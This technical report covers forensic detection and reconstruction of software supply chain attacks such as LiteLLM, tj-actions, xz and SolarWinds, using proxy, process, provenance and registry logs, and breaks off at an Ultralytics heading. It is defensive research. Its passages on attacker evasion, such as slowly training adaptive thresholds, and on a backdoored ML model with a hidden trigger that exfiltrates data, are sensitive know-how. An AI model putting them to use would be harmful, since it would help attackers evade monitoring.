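Attackers can change the domains and addresses they use faster than defenders can circulate lists of them. The malicious LiteLLM releases of 24 March 2026 sent data to two domains. Three days later, according to Akamai, what appears to be the same group published malicious versions of Telnyx, a Python package for a phone and messaging service. These sent data straight to the numerical address 83.142.209.203. A search for the LiteLLM domains would have missed this attack, and so would any search of DNS logs, because a program that already has the address doesn't look it up. Oprea and colleagues also excluded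 numerical addresses from their analysis. The address would appear in connection logs, if the company kept them.

Other attackers use services that their victims already trust. Splunk's *Defending Against npm Supply Chain Attacks* describes Shai-Hulud, a self-spreading attack that infected more than 500 npm packages in September 2025 and put the secrets it stole in public GitHub repositories. Developers' machines routinely connect to GitHub, so a connection to it is little evidence of an attack. Splunk instead searches for files that the malware added to victims' repositories, such as shai-hulud-workflow.yml, a name unlikely to be chosen by chance. A later version of the malware used discussion.yaml, which could easily be the name of a harmless file.

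Encryption limits what a reviewer can learn from a match in the logs. NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* explains that the LiteLLM malware encrypted the stolen data with a random key, then encrypted that key so that only the attackers could recover it. Even a company whose proxy decrypts web traffic would have seen only an unreadable archive. Its log could still show which machine sent the archive, when, and perhaps how large it was. Some malware also hides its DNS lookups. Paine and colleagues mention DNS-over-HTTPS, which sends each lookup inside ordinary encrypted web traffic.

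People are more likely than programs to miss an imitation domain. LiteLLM's real website is litellm.ai, and the attackers used litellm.cloud. Someone skimming the connections of a machine that runs LiteLLM would expect to see a LiteLLM address, and NetSPI believes the attackers chose the name for this reason. Once the domain is on a published list, a program will find it every time. Before then, a company can list the domains that each of its products uses and check any other domain containing the product's name. This list has to be kept up to date because legitimate vendors buy new domains too.

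### Counting rare destinations and programs

Without a list, a reviewer can start by assuming that malware does something unusual. To find unusual destinations, the reviewer counts how many different machines contacted each domain each day and checks whether any machine had contacted it before. Oprea and colleagues called a domain rare if fewer than ten machines contacted it that day and nobody in the company had contacted it earlier in their records, which went back at least a month.

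On an average day this reduced about 600,000 domains to 59,000. That is still too many for any team to read through, so a rarity count is useful mainly for narrowing the data before another test.

The reviewer can check processes the same way, grouping process events by the program's hash, or by its command line and parent process, and counting the machines in each group. In a cluster of 200 identical training machines, a program that ran on only one of them is worth checking. Temporary folder names and job numbers make ordinary commands appear unique, so the reviewer needs to remove them from command lines before grouping. Many build machines last only for one job, so for these the reviewer can count repositories or workflows instead of machines.

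The ten-machine limit works poorly for supply chain attacks. Oprea and colleagues expected an intruder to start with a few machines, but a poisoned package can reach hundreds of build machines in one morning. The limit would then exclude the attacker's domain as too popular. A reviewer looking for such an attack should drop the limit and examine every new domain, starting with those that installers or build tools contacted.

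Shortening domains to two parts can also hide an attack. In March 2025 an attacker altered tj-actions/changed-files, a component that more than 23,000 repositories used in their GitHub pipelines. *Harden-Runner detection* (Sharma, 2025) describes how the altered component downloaded a script from gist.githubusercontent.com. Shortened to githubusercontent.com, that domain looks like one most GitHub pipelines contact many times a day. For platforms that host files from many people, the reviewer should keep the full domain name and, if the proxy recorded it, the full web address.

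### Comparing a program before and after an update

A reviewer who knows when a program changed version can ask what it began doing afterwards. Jandali, Sheybani and colleagues (2026), in *Preflight*, give a formula for this. F(P, A) is the set of security-relevant actions that they observe when application A uses package version P, such as addresses contacted, programs started and files written. For a new version v and an older version b, the change is:

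Δ = F(v, A) \ F(b, A)

The backslash means that Δ excludes everything in the older version's set. For example, if the old version contacted api.openai.com and the new one contacts both api.openai.com and models.litellm.cloud, Δ contains only models.litellm.cloud.

They tried this on LiteLLM by running versions 1.82.6 and 1.82.7 in an isolated container. When their test application used LiteLLM as a proxy, the new version showed 14 serious new behaviours (two network addresses and 12 programs). When the application used it only as a client library, it showed none. Both results are correct, because the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded the proxy. A comparison that finds no serious new behaviours therefore applies only to the way the package was used in the test.

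Stored logs allow a rougher version of the same comparison. The reviewer might compare a service's connections in the two weeks before an upgrade with those in the two weeks after, and list the new destinations. Unlike researchers with a container, the reviewer cannot hold everything else constant, so a new customer or a changed setting can also add destinations. Examining similar machines that did not upgrade helps, because if they began contacting the same address in the same week, the upgrade probably isn't the cause.

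The method needs an older version to compare with. *Operational Runtime Behavior Mining for Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (2026) identifies this dependence on paired baselines as a common weakness. A typosquatted package, for example, has no trustworthy earlier release. Jandali and colleagues had the same problem with DurableTask, a compromised package for which they had no safe earlier version. Their system labelled it malicious because it contacted three addresses. The label was correct, but two of the addresses belonged to the test environment and were not evidence of an attack.

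Some products compare activity with a running average instead of a single earlier version. StepSecurity's *Detections* documents one such rule for access tokens on GitHub. The product learns how many events a token produces in an active hour, then updates this rate after each one:

new rate = 0.3 × events in the latest hour + 0.7 × old rate

It raises an alert when an hour contains at least 30 events and at least ten times the learned rate. For a token that averages four events an hour, the alert comes at 40. A thief who makes 39 requests in an hour triggers no alert but raises the learned rate to 14.5, which allows 144 requests in the next hour without an alert. Axelsson noted in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that an attacker can gradually train a self-adjusting system to treat an intrusion as normal. Someone reviewing old logs can avoid this problem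 by calculating the normal rate from a period before the suspected theft and keeping it fixed.

### Finding regularly timed connections

A backdoor often contacts its operator at fixed intervals to ask for instructions, whereas people browse the web irregularly. The reviewer takes every connection from one machine to one destination, sorts them by start time and calculates the gap between each start and the next. *Network Security Modeling using NetFlow Data* (2021) uses the average gap and the standard deviation, which measures how much the gaps vary. A low standard deviation suggests that a timer is starting the connections.

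Oprea and colleagues first tried the standard deviation of the gaps between connections, but found that one unusual gap could greatly increase it. Suppose malware on a laptop connects about every ten minutes, producing 19 gaps of 597 to 603 seconds, and then the laptop sleeps for eight hours. The standard deviation of the 19 gaps is at most 3 seconds. Adding the 28,800-second gap raises it to more than 6,000 seconds, so the connections no longer look regular.

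Their solution was to sort the gaps into groups and compare the result with a perfectly regular pattern. The first gap starts a group. Each later gap joins an existing group if it falls within a chosen distance of that group's first member, and otherwise starts a new one. With a distance of 10 seconds, the laptop's gaps form two groups, one with 95 per cent of them and one with 5 per cent. A perfect timer would have 100 per cent in a single group. The researchers measure the difference between the two patterns with a formula called the Jeffrey divergence:

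D = Σ [hᵢ log(hᵢ/mᵢ) + kᵢ log(kᵢ/mᵢ)]

Here hᵢ is the observed share of gaps in group i, kᵢ is the share that a perfect timer would have, and mᵢ is the average of the two. With natural logarithms, the laptop scores about 0.04, where zero means perfectly regular. Twenty gaps that all fell into different groups would score about 1.19. A threshold between these values separates the two cases, despite the laptop's long sleep.

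Plenty of harmless software also runs on timers. Update checkers and monitoring tools connect at fixed intervals, and a nightly build contacts its usual destinations every 24 hours. Oprea and colleagues therefore applied the timing test only to rare domains, then added other evidence such as how recently someone had registered the domain.

This test would miss many recent supply chain attacks, because malware that collects credentials, sends one archive and stops leaves no gaps between connections to measure. An attacker can also randomise the timing. Only 4 of the 43 backdoor samples that Oprea and colleagues examined did so, but all 43 came from a single hacking group and are now more than a decade old. The method is better suited to finding a backdoor that an attacker left behind than to finding the original theft.

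### Why most alerts are false

The rarity of attacks limits all these methods. Suppose a company has records of 100,000 package installations, two of them malicious. A rule flags any installation that starts a command shell in an unusual way. It catches 90 per cent of malicious installations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. The company would then have to check about 100 harmless installations to find at most two malicious ones.

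On average the rule will catch 1.8 of the two malicious installations. It will also flag 0.1 per cent of the other 99,998, or about 100. The share of alerts that are real is therefore 1.8 / (1.8 + 100), or just under 1.8 per cent. The general formula is Bayes' theorem, where I means an intrusion and A an alert:

P(I | A) = P(I) × P(A | I) / [P(I) × P(A | I) + P(not I) × P(A | not I)]

Axelsson applied the formula to a small computer network with the same proportions, two intrusions in 100,000 events. If a detector caught every intrusion but also flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless events, only about 2 per cent of its alerts would be real. Improving the detection rate hardly helps. For half of its alerts to be real, the shell rule could flag at most about one in 55,000 harmless installations.

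Few tests are large enough to show that a rule is that accurate. Jandali and colleagues tested 100 harmless packages and had no false alarms. This is encouraging, but a system that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of harmless packages would get the same result about 90 per cent of the time, and one that wrongly flagged 1 per cent would get it more than a third of the time.

Adding a second condition can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the company also checks whether each installation contacted a domain that none of its machines had contacted before. This check catches 90 per cent of malicious installations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If the two conditions are independent, requiring both reduces the 100 false alarms to one, but it also lowers the chance of catching each malicious installation from 90 to 81 per cent.

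The two conditions are probably not independent. Splunk mentions Puppeteer, a harmless browser automation tool whose installer downloads a copy of Chrome. A package like this could start a shell and contact a new domain for the same innocent reason. If half of the shell rule's false alarms also involve a new domain, about 50 remain. If all of them do, the extra condition removes no false alarms and still misses some attacks that the shell rule alone would catch.

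| Alert when an installation | Malicious ones caught, on average | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts an unusual shell | 1.80 | 100 | 1.8% |
| Does so and contacts a new domain (independent) | 1.62 | 1 | 62% |
| Does both (half of the false alarms overlap) | 1.62 | 50 | 3.1% |
| Does both (all of the false alarms overlap) | 1.62 | 100 | 1.6% |

Before relying on the extra condition, a reviewer can estimate how often it also flags harmless installations that the shell rule has already flagged. Checking 30 or 40 of the shell rule's known false alarms would give a rough estimate.

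One harmless change can set off many alerts. *Harden-Runner Detects New Traffic to release-assets.githubusercontent.com Across Multiple Customers* (Akhigbe, 2025) describes a false alarm in April 2025, when StepSecurity's monitoring product began flagging connections to that domain at several unrelated customers. GitHub had started serving some downloads from the new address, which caused all the alerts. StepSecurity's engineers quickly suspected this and asked GitHub, which confirmed it. Counting each customer as separate evidence would have made an attack seem much more likely than it was.

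The base-rate problem is worse for live monitoring than for a single retrospective review. Axelsson was concerned with staff who face false alarms every day and learn to ignore them. A reviewer who gets 102 alerts once, and spends 20 minutes on each, can check them all in about 34 hours, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend finding a stolen production key. On a dataset a hundred times larger, the same rule becomes useless unless the company has a hundred times as many reviewers.

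### How unknown attacks first came to light

One of the best-known supply chain attacks had no published indicators until a developer discovered it by accident. In early 2024 an attacker hid a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of xz, a set of compression tools. On some Linux systems, the remote login server loads xz's library indirectly, which gave the backdoor a way into the server. Andres Freund, a database developer, noticed that logins on his test systems were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024) gives the time for a failed login as 0.299 seconds before the backdoor and 0.807 seconds after it.

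Freund had made a before-and-after comparison, but he did not use stored security logs. Login records normally include the user, the time and the outcome, but not the processor time. Even a deliberate test could have missed the delay, because it did not appear when Freund first started the login server outside the system's usual service manager. At first he thought the problem lay in Debian's own package. He also said he was not a security researcher.

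Logs played a larger part in the SolarWinds case. Attackers had put a backdoor into updates for Orion, SolarWinds' network management software, and used it to enter the security company FireEye. FireEye's chief executive described the discovery to Congress in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021). In late November 2020, an alert showed that an employee's account had registered a second phone for receiving login codes. Such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out, and Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* reports that this one had a severity rating of zero. FireEye's staff asked the employee, who had not registered the second phone.

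That conversation revealed the intrusion but not how the attackers got in. More than 100 employees worked on the case over the following weeks. After following nearly every other lead, they examined a SolarWinds server and took its software apart to look for hidden code. A FireEye executive told Bloomberg Law that they went through 50,000 lines of code (*FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack*, 2020).

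The stored records had not exposed the attackers earlier, although the attackers had been in FireEye's network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for 'several months' in FireEye's network* reports that Mandia told senators the attackers might be active for three hours one day and then return a week later. A search for regular connections would have been unlikely to find intruders who worked like that.

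Most other victims also failed to detect the breach themselves. Mandia testified that dozens of organisations learned of their breaches only when law enforcement or a business partner told them. The Record reports Senator Mark Warner's view that nobody would have found the campaign yet if FireEye had not come forward. FireEye published indicators on 13 December, the day after it informed SolarWinds, after which any Orion customer could search its own records for them.

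Several other discoveries began outside the logs. The malware in LiteLLM was noticed after it crashed a laptop. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* mentions that in 2021 a user of Codecov, a code-testing service, found that a script's hash did not match the published one.

The tj-actions compromise of March 2025 is the clearest counterexample. Sharma reports that StepSecurity found it when its product, which was comparing connections as they happened rather than searching old records, flagged one that was missing from a pipeline's baseline. A copy of GitHub's advisory on Ecosyste.ms also credits the company, but the advisory recommends StepSecurity's product by name, so its account may have come from StepSecurity too. Sharma puts the start of the attack at about 16:00 UTC and the company's confirmation at 17:00, but Esler (2025), in *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*, puts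 the start at 16:57:45. StepSecurity is unlikely to have confirmed the attack in just over two minutes, so at least one of these times is probably approximate.

These cases suggest that systematic review of stored logs rarely leads to the first discovery of a supply chain attack. It is much more useful afterwards, when thousands of organisations need to know whether the same attack reached them. But a handful of famous cases is weak evidence. People retell the story of the half-second delay because it is surprising, while a company that finds an intruder in last month's proxy logs has little reason to publish the fact.

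Some evidence also suggests that unguided searches can work. Oprea and colleagues flagged 375 domains in one month of the company's proxy logs, then checked them manually with its security team and found that 289 were malicious or suspicious. Several months later, 98 of those were still unreported on VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus products. The domains came from malware of all kinds in an office network in 2014, so the same methods might do worse on build machines, where new packages and destinations appear every day.

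## Joining several logs to reconstruct an attack

Suppose a search turns up a package installation on a build machine, a connection to an unfamiliar address and an unexpected use of a cloud key. These could be three steps of one attack or three unrelated events. To find out, investigators use event correlation, which means linking entries from different logs into a sequence in which each event plausibly led to the next. They can do this by hand for a few dozen entries, and programs follow much the same procedure for millions.

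### From separate entries to a path

The investigator first converts all timestamps to UTC, as Oprea and colleagues did with their proxy logs. This removes differences between time zones but does not correct errors in the clocks themselves. Heinzl and Nissl (2026), in *SoK*, cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74 per cent had clocks within ten seconds of a reference. Their rule is that timestamps from two machines show which of two events came first only if they differ by more than the sum of the two clocks' maximum errors. If one clock may be wrong by up to two seconds and the other by up to three, a gap of six seconds shows which event came first, but a gap of four does not.

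Some timestamps show when an event happened, and others show when its record reached a central log store, which may be several minutes later. Mixing the two can make a theft appear to come before the software installation that caused it.

The investigator then uses rules to tag entries with phases of the attack. A simple scheme has five phases: install, authentication, download, outbound connection and exfiltration. A rule might tag any command containing "pip install" as an install. Most entries match no rule and are discarded, while some match several.

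Next come the links. Entry *a* links to a later entry *b* if they share a join key and are close enough in time:

key(a) = key(b) and 0 ≤ t(b) − t(a) ≤ W

Here t is the time of an entry and W is the longest gap allowed. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) gives a typical query of this kind, which finds users who logged in from two different addresses within 60 seconds.

Joining logs on machine name links everything that ran on the machine, including its harmless programs. Joining on process number as well narrows this to one program, but only until the operating system reuses the number. If the gap W is too long, the join links unrelated events, and if it is too short, the join splits real attacks into pieces. Heinzl and Nissl describe a detector that analyzed 15 minutes of activity at a time, although the attack steps in its test network came 45 to 75 minutes apart.

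In the last step, the program starts from an installation, follows every link to a later entry, and continues from each of those entries until no links remain. A path that reaches exfiltration is a possible account of the attack, but someone still has to check it.

### A worked example with five entries

Suppose a build machine called build-7 installs a malicious package, and the company finds five relevant entries in four logs.

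| Entry | Time (UTC) | Log | Contents | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:00:05 | Process events | On build-7, pip installs a package and starts process 417 | Install |
| 2 | 10:00:09 | Process events | On build-7, process 417 runs a command that fetches stage2.py | Download |
| 3 | 10:00:12 | Host network events | On build-7, process 417 connects from port 50122 to 203.0.113.9 | Outbound connection |
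| 4 | 10:00:16 | Firewall | build-7, port 50122, has sent 4 MB to 203.0.113.9 | Exfiltration |
| 5 | 10:07:40 | Cloud audit | Someone at 203.0.113.9 uses the build's access key | Authentication |

The firewall's clock was 15 seconds slow, so entry 4 originally had the time 10:00:01, four seconds before the installation. Without the correction, the data would seem to have left before the malware arrived.

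Process 417 on build-7 links entries 1, 2 and 3. Entries 3 and 4 share a machine, a port and a destination, which together identify the connection. Entries 4 and 5 share the outside address. With W set to ten minutes, a path runs from the installation through all five entries.

The link to entry 5 is the weakest. An attacker may well use a stolen key from a different address, and then the investigator needs some other reason to connect the two events, such as evidence that process 417 could read that key. Heinzl and Nissl similarly point out that when someone logs in with a stolen password, the login record shows the account and the address but not where the person got the password.

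Suppose that build-7's network log does not record process numbers. Entry 3 then shows only that build-7 connected to 203.0.113.9. All five entries still exist and have their phases, but the path is split in two, with the installation and download in one part and the connection, transfer and key in the other. Only the machine's name and their timing, three seconds apart, link the two parts. If 20 other programs were running on build-7 at the time, any of them could have made the connection.

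The company still knows that data left build-7 and that an outsider used its key, but it can no longer show that the package was responsible. This makes it harder to tell whether other machines with the package are in danger and what the 4 MB contained. The best guide to the contents was the list of files process 417 could read.

Using several logs also makes an attack harder to hide. An attacker who controls build-7 may be able to delete or alter entries 1 to 3, but would need separate access to change the firewall and cloud records.

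### Provenance graphs

A provenance graph stores many of these links in advance. *PIDSMaker* (2026) defines it as a directed graph G = (V, E), where V is a set of processes, files and network connections, and E is a set of interactions between them, such as a process reading a file. Each interaction usually has a type and a time. The records come from low-level operating system auditing, so they cover what programs did even if the programs wrote no logs.

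*ProGQL* (2025) explains that an investigator can follow the graph backward from a suspicious event towards the attacker's point of entry, or forward to the consequences. A backward search from the transfer in entry 4 would find process 417, then pip, then the package. A forward search from process 417 would find every file it wrote. If one of those files went into a container image, the investigator would know to look for machines that ran the image. These searches don't require a list of known malicious domains or hashes.

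Heinzl and Nissl note that a path in the graph establishes a dependency but doesn't show what passed along it. If a process read a password file and then sent data to a server, the data could have included the password, but the graph doesn't prove that it did.

The same property causes trouble with busy programs. Suppose a long-running process reads 100 files and then writes 100 others. Any of the new files could depend on any of the old ones, which gives 10,000 possible dependencies, of which perhaps one matters. This is called dependency explosion. In *SherAgent*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied it at the security centre of a large internet company, where most attack chains they analysed had three to ten steps. Two existing tools that filter the graph for anomalous parts still kept averages of 1,918 and 1,168 nodes per case.

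The graphs also take up a lot of space, with millions of nodes and edges on a production system. Many systems therefore merge or discard repetitive records, especially file reads and writes. Li and colleagues list this as one reason links go missing.

A missing link can make a search fail. Li and colleagues assembled 125 cases with missing records and 50 with complete ones. DepImpact, a tool that strictly follows recorded links, found the attacker's entry point in all 50 complete cases and in none of the other 125. It also named a wrong entry point in at least 41 of the complete cases.

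In its developers' tests, SherAgent solved 110 to 113 of the 125 broken cases, depending on the run. When a link is missing, it uses a language model to search for similar file names, folders and commands. In one case, Python had contacted a malicious address, but the logs had no record of Python running the script responsible. SherAgent used the file name and folder as substitute join keys to trace the script to a renamed file, then to an archive called Revit.zip, and finally to the program that downloaded the archive.

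Such substitutes are less reliable because unrelated files often have the same name. SherAgent marks the links it infers this way as potential correlations. In 25 further cases that nobody could solve from the available records, it still reported an entry point two or three times, compared with eight times for DepImpact and all 25 times for each of the two anomaly-based tools.

Researchers also use provenance graphs to detect attacks automatically, but these detectors perform worse outside the laboratory. In *How Far Should We Need to Go*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested five detectors on data from a technology company's customers. When they trained a detector on one machine and tested it on another, its ability to separate malicious from harmless activity fell by about 27 per cent on average. Three of the five had false positive rates above 23 per cent on machines where normal activity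 changed often. Someone tracing a known malicious package avoids much of this difficulty because the search starts from a confirmed event and doesn't depend on a model of normal behaviour.

Despite the similar name, an attack graph shows only what an attacker could do. *Finding Software Supply Chain Attack Paths with Logical Attack Graphs* (Soeiro, Robert and Zacchiroli, 2025) extends a tool that takes facts about a network and its software and works out how an attacker could move through them. One of the paper's rules, for instance, treats a signing key as compromised if it was on a compromised machine. The resulting graph can suggest which logs to search, but it contains no evidence that an attack happened.

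### The SynthChain experiment

A company investigating a real attack rarely learns everything that happened, so it cannot tell how much its reconstruction missed. SynthChain, a 2026 dataset, avoids this problem by simulating seven supply chain attacks, modelled on real malicious packages and campaigns, on Windows, Linux and container systems. Other programs generated ordinary activity during the attacks, such as web browsing, remote logins and software updates. The dataset has about 590,000 events. It includes 2,919 log lines confirmed by hand as traces of the attacks, spread over 22 of the 40 log files.

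The team then tried to reconstruct each attack with a program much like the procedure above. It used text-matching rules to tag the five phases, linked entries that shared an identifier or had matching network details within a limited time, and extracted ordered sequences. The rules were the same for all seven attacks. The team worked out which phases the program should find from the techniques each attack used, 27 phases in total. Step recall is the share of these that the program found.

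The study gives recall for each attack as a fraction, which converts to the following counts.

| Attack | Expected steps | Best single source | Best pair | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stegano: misspelled Python package, code hidden in an image | 4 | 1 | – | 1 |
| Starter: misspelled package that runs at every login | 4 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Parallel: npm package that runs several scripts | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
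| NPMEX: two npm packages that work together | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3CX: tampered software installer | 4 | – | – | 1 |
| CloudEX: leaked pipeline credentials | 4 | 1 | – | 1 |
| LayerInj: tampered model | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **Step recall** | | **9 of 23 (0.391)** | **7 of 11 (0.636)** | **13 of 27 (0.481)** |

Even with every log available, the program found fewer than half of the expected steps. It did worst on Stegano, 3CX and CloudEX, where it found one step out of four. Gaps in the logs may partly explain the CloudEX result, because the attacker worked mainly through cloud services, logging in with leaked credentials and altering a stored build file. The team suggests that records from the cloud's identity system would have helped more than additional logs from the machine.

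The steps did not always appear in the expected order. In NPMEX, the program found an outbound connection first, then the installation, then the download. Heinzl and Nissl mention a system that discards sequences whose phases are out of order. A similar rule here could have discarded the NPMEX reconstruction, which was one of the best in the study.

### Do two sources help by 1.6 times?

The team reports in its summary that combining two complementary sources improves reconstruction by about 1.6 times. Dividing the recall of the best pairs by that of the best single sources gives this figure (0.636 / 0.391 = 1.63). But the team scored the best pairs on three attacks and the best single sources on those three plus three others. The additional attacks include Stegano and CloudEX, where the program found only one step whichever sources it used.

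A fairer comparison uses only the three attacks that have scores for both single sources and pairs. Across these attacks, the best single sources revealed five of the 11 expected steps and the best pairs revealed seven, or 1.4 times as many. The gain was one step in each of the two npm attacks.

Dividing the average for pairs (0.430) by the average for single sources (0.263) also gives a ratio of about 1.6. But these averages again cover different sets of attacks, five for the pairs and six for the single sources, so neither calculation supports a general multiplier.

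The choice of logs had a clearer effect than their number. In the two npm attacks, the program found two of the eight expected steps using records from Zeek, the network monitor, and Linux audit records, but five using Zeek records and the general system log. In all three attacks with scores for pairs of logs, the program found no more steps with every available source than with the best pair.

Extra sources did help elsewhere. On the six attacks that were also scored with a single source, recall was 12 of 23 with all sources and 9 of 23 with the best single source. A company that doesn't know which attack it faces can't choose the best pair in advance, so it has good reason to keep more than two kinds of log.

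### Evidence that the rules missed

With all sources, the program missed 14 of the 27 steps. The team went back to the raw logs to find out why, using only records that a victim would have had. In ten cases, the logs contained the evidence, but the program's conservative rules did not detect it. The other four, all exfiltration steps, were ambiguous. In the 3CX attack, for instance, the logs showed connections to outside addresses but not how much data they carried or in which direction.

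If better rules had recovered all ten, recall would have risen from 13 of 27 to 23 of 27, or 0.85. That figure is optimistic, because the auditors knew what each attack had done and looser rules would also tag more harmless activity. Still, it suggests that the low recall in this study was due more to the rules than to the logs.

In the Stegano case, the victim installed a package called colorsapi, whose name imitates that of the real package colorapi. The installer downloaded an 8.6 MB image with a program hidden in it, and that program connected to the attacker's server. The reconstruction contained only the installation, although the raw logs also showed Python making 46 connections with SSH, a protocol for remote logins that people normally use through a dedicated program. All 73 Python processes were running from a folder named colorsapi-6.6.7. The rules did not include that folder name,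 but an investigator who searched for it could have linked nearly everything the malware did.

In NPMEX, the reconstruction may have been correct to omit exfiltration. The malicious packages fetched and ran another program, and their published code contained no routine for collecting and sending data, so the downloaded program would have carried out any theft. The study still counts exfiltration as an expected step that the reconstruction missed.

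### Traces without links

The logs look far more complete in a separate part of the study. The team used the attacker's own timeline to divide the seven attacks into 47 smaller steps, and found that 37 steps (79 per cent) had left at least one confirmed trace.

| Kind of step | Left a trace |
|---|---|
| Getting in, running code, contacting the attacker's server, staying in place, avoiding detection, sending data out | 31 of 31 |
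| Exploring the machine | 2 of 6 |
| Collecting files | 4 of 9 |
| Stealing credentials | 0 of 1 |

Nine of the ten invisible steps happened inside the memory of malware that was already running, so they created no new process or file to record. Encryption hid the tenth. The attacker chose what to take during the steps that left the fewest traces, which makes it harder for a company to work out what it lost.

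The team found that none of the links between phases was fully connected. Four were weak and four were gaps. This is compatible with the 37 traces, because steps can leave traces that can't be linked to each other. In the build-7 example, removing one process number broke the path even though all five steps still had a trace.

The two tests also started from different information. To confirm a trace, the team could use the attacker's timeline to look for matching traffic at the right minute. The reconstruction program had no timeline, only an encrypted connection among thousands of others. A real victim's situation is usually closer to the program's. All six exfiltration steps in the detailed list left a trace, but the program recognised exfiltration in only two of the seven attacks.

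The study's overall reconstruction score does not capture this problem. For each attack, the team multiplies step recall by the share of neighbouring steps no more than ten minutes apart. With all sources, the average score is 0.488. This equals the average of the seven recall figures, so the time condition never lowered a score. The score therefore measures how many steps the program found and is little evidence of whether they belong together.

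Even when incomplete, linking had the practical benefit of reducing false alarms. The team found 74 periods of harmless activity that looked like the start of an attack. When it also required a later step, such as an outbound connection, the count fell to 21, and at least one period from each of the seven attacks remained. The requirement also discarded real evidence, since the number of periods containing attack activity fell from 71 to 36. It is therefore better suited to deciding which machines to examine first than to listing everything the attacker did.

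### The tampered model

In LayerInj, the attack most relevant to machine learning, a company deploys a model that someone has altered. The model works normally until an input matches a hidden trigger, and then it connects to the attacker's server and sends data. Logs from one network tool, Suricata, were enough to find two of the three expected steps, the outbound connection and the exfiltration. Adding all the other logs revealed no more steps. Zeek had recorded the model's download as a file transfer, but the rules missed it.

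The extra logs also led the program to tag an installation and an authentication that were not part of the attack, so only two of its four reported steps were correct, a precision of 0.5. This figure follows from the study's description of the attack, but it conflicts with the summary table, which gives an average precision of 1.000 across all seven attacks.

Two steps out of three is a fairly good result, but it depended on the model contacting a server. Loading and running a tampered model looks the same to the operating system as loading and running any other. If the attacker had only wanted the model to give wrong answers to certain questions, these logs might have shown nothing unusual after the download. Finding that kind of tampering requires testing the model itself.

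Some of the same researchers later tried to improve on fixed rules in *FuseChain* (Tan, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a program on provenance graphs built from the SynthChain logs. The program learns which interactions are normal and ranks the rest by how surprising they are. A second program then assigns attack stages to the 500 highest-ranked events. On average, it recovered 88.1% of the observable stages. It recovered all of them in five attacks, but only 33.3% in the tampered-model attack.

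These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones. They cover only "observable" stages, meaning those with a known trace in the logs, which leaves out 12 of the 48 stages in the seven attacks. The scoring is also generous, because a stage counts as recovered if the program gives that label to any of the 500 events, even if the label is wrong. When Tan and colleagues used the true labels, the 500 events contained evidence of only 0.476 of the observable stages. Nearly half of the stages that the program appeared to recover therefore had no known evidence among the events it selected, so an investigator should treat its output as a list of events to check.

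### Reconstruction from partial logs

SynthChain also tested reconstruction with many log entries missing, since some companies keep only a sample of their logs to save money. It randomly kept 75, 50, 25 or 10 per cent of the entries from each source and repeated each test five times. Reconstruction from several sources got worse more slowly than reconstruction from one, and at 25 per cent it still retained a larger share of its original performance. At 10 per cent, every combination of sources did badly.

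A little arithmetic explains the pattern. If a step left n entries and each survives with probability r, the chance that at least one remains is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With r at 25 per cent, a step that produced ten entries has a 94 per cent chance of having at least one in the sampled log, while a step that produced one entry has a 25 per cent chance. Sampling therefore usually keeps some record of long transfers and repeated connections, but often loses an installation that was logged on a single line. A second source helps because it may hold another record of the same step.

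A link is lost more easily than a step, because both of its entries have to survive. If each entry exists in only one record, the chance that both survive is 0.25 × 0.25, or about 6 per cent. All five entries from build-7 would survive together about once in a thousand times.

Random sampling still does less damage than losing one log completely, because it tends to leave a few entries of every kind. If build-7's network events had expired a week before the other logs, the company would have kept four of the five entries but lost the only one connecting process 417 to the outside address.

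## Tracing tampering through build, registry and signing records

An organisation that installed a malicious release can usually work out when it arrived, but must rely on the publisher, who holds most of the relevant records, to learn how the malware got into it. The answer affects which other releases users need to check. If an attacker uploaded one bad file with a stolen password, the publisher's other releases are probably safe, but if the attacker controlled the build system for two weeks, every release from those weeks needs checking.

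### The records a release leaves behind

A release passes through several systems on its way from a programmer's edit to a user's download, and most of them keep records.

| Record | Who usually holds it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-control audit log | Publisher and code host | Which account changed a setting, pushed code or deleted a record | Whether the account's owner did it |
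| Build log | Publisher and pipeline host | What started the build, where the code came from, which commands ran | What a compromised tool did without printing anything |
| Registry upload record | Registry | When each file arrived, its hash, which credential authorised it | How the uploader made the file |
| Signature | Anyone with the file | That the holder of a certain key signed exactly this file | Whether the file is safe |
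| Attestation | Registry or public log | Which workflow built or published the file | Whether somebody had tampered with the workflow or the code |

The code host keeps an audit log of administrative actions, such as switching off branch protection, the rules that stop people from changing important code without approval. Git, the system most projects use to store code, keeps a separate history of changes to the code itself. An attacker can rewrite that history with a force push, which replaces the commits on a branch, but the audit log should still show the force push.

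An attestation is a signed statement of where and how a publisher built a release. PyPI pairs attestations with a system called Trusted Publishing. Traditionally, a publisher uploads files with an API token, a long-lived secret that works for anyone who steals it. Under Trusted Publishing, the project tells PyPI in advance which build workflow may publish. When that workflow runs, the service hosting it confirms its identity, and PyPI issues a short-lived credential. The workflow can also sign an attestation through Sigstore, a free signing service whose public log accepts new entries but no deletions.

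An investigator can start the timeline with the upload, because the registry recorded its time and an attacker on the publisher's side could not change it. The investigator then identifies the credential used for the upload. If it belonged to a workflow, the investigator looks for the run, the code it built, and the accounts that started and approved it. The audit log may show earlier changes to the workflow or its protections. The investigator also needs to find out when someone other than the owner first used each account involved, and to examine the hours after the upload, when the attacker may have deleted records.

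The date on a Git commit comes from the programmer's own computer and can be set to anything, so the arrival time recorded by the code host's server is more reliable.

### Ultralytics, December 2024

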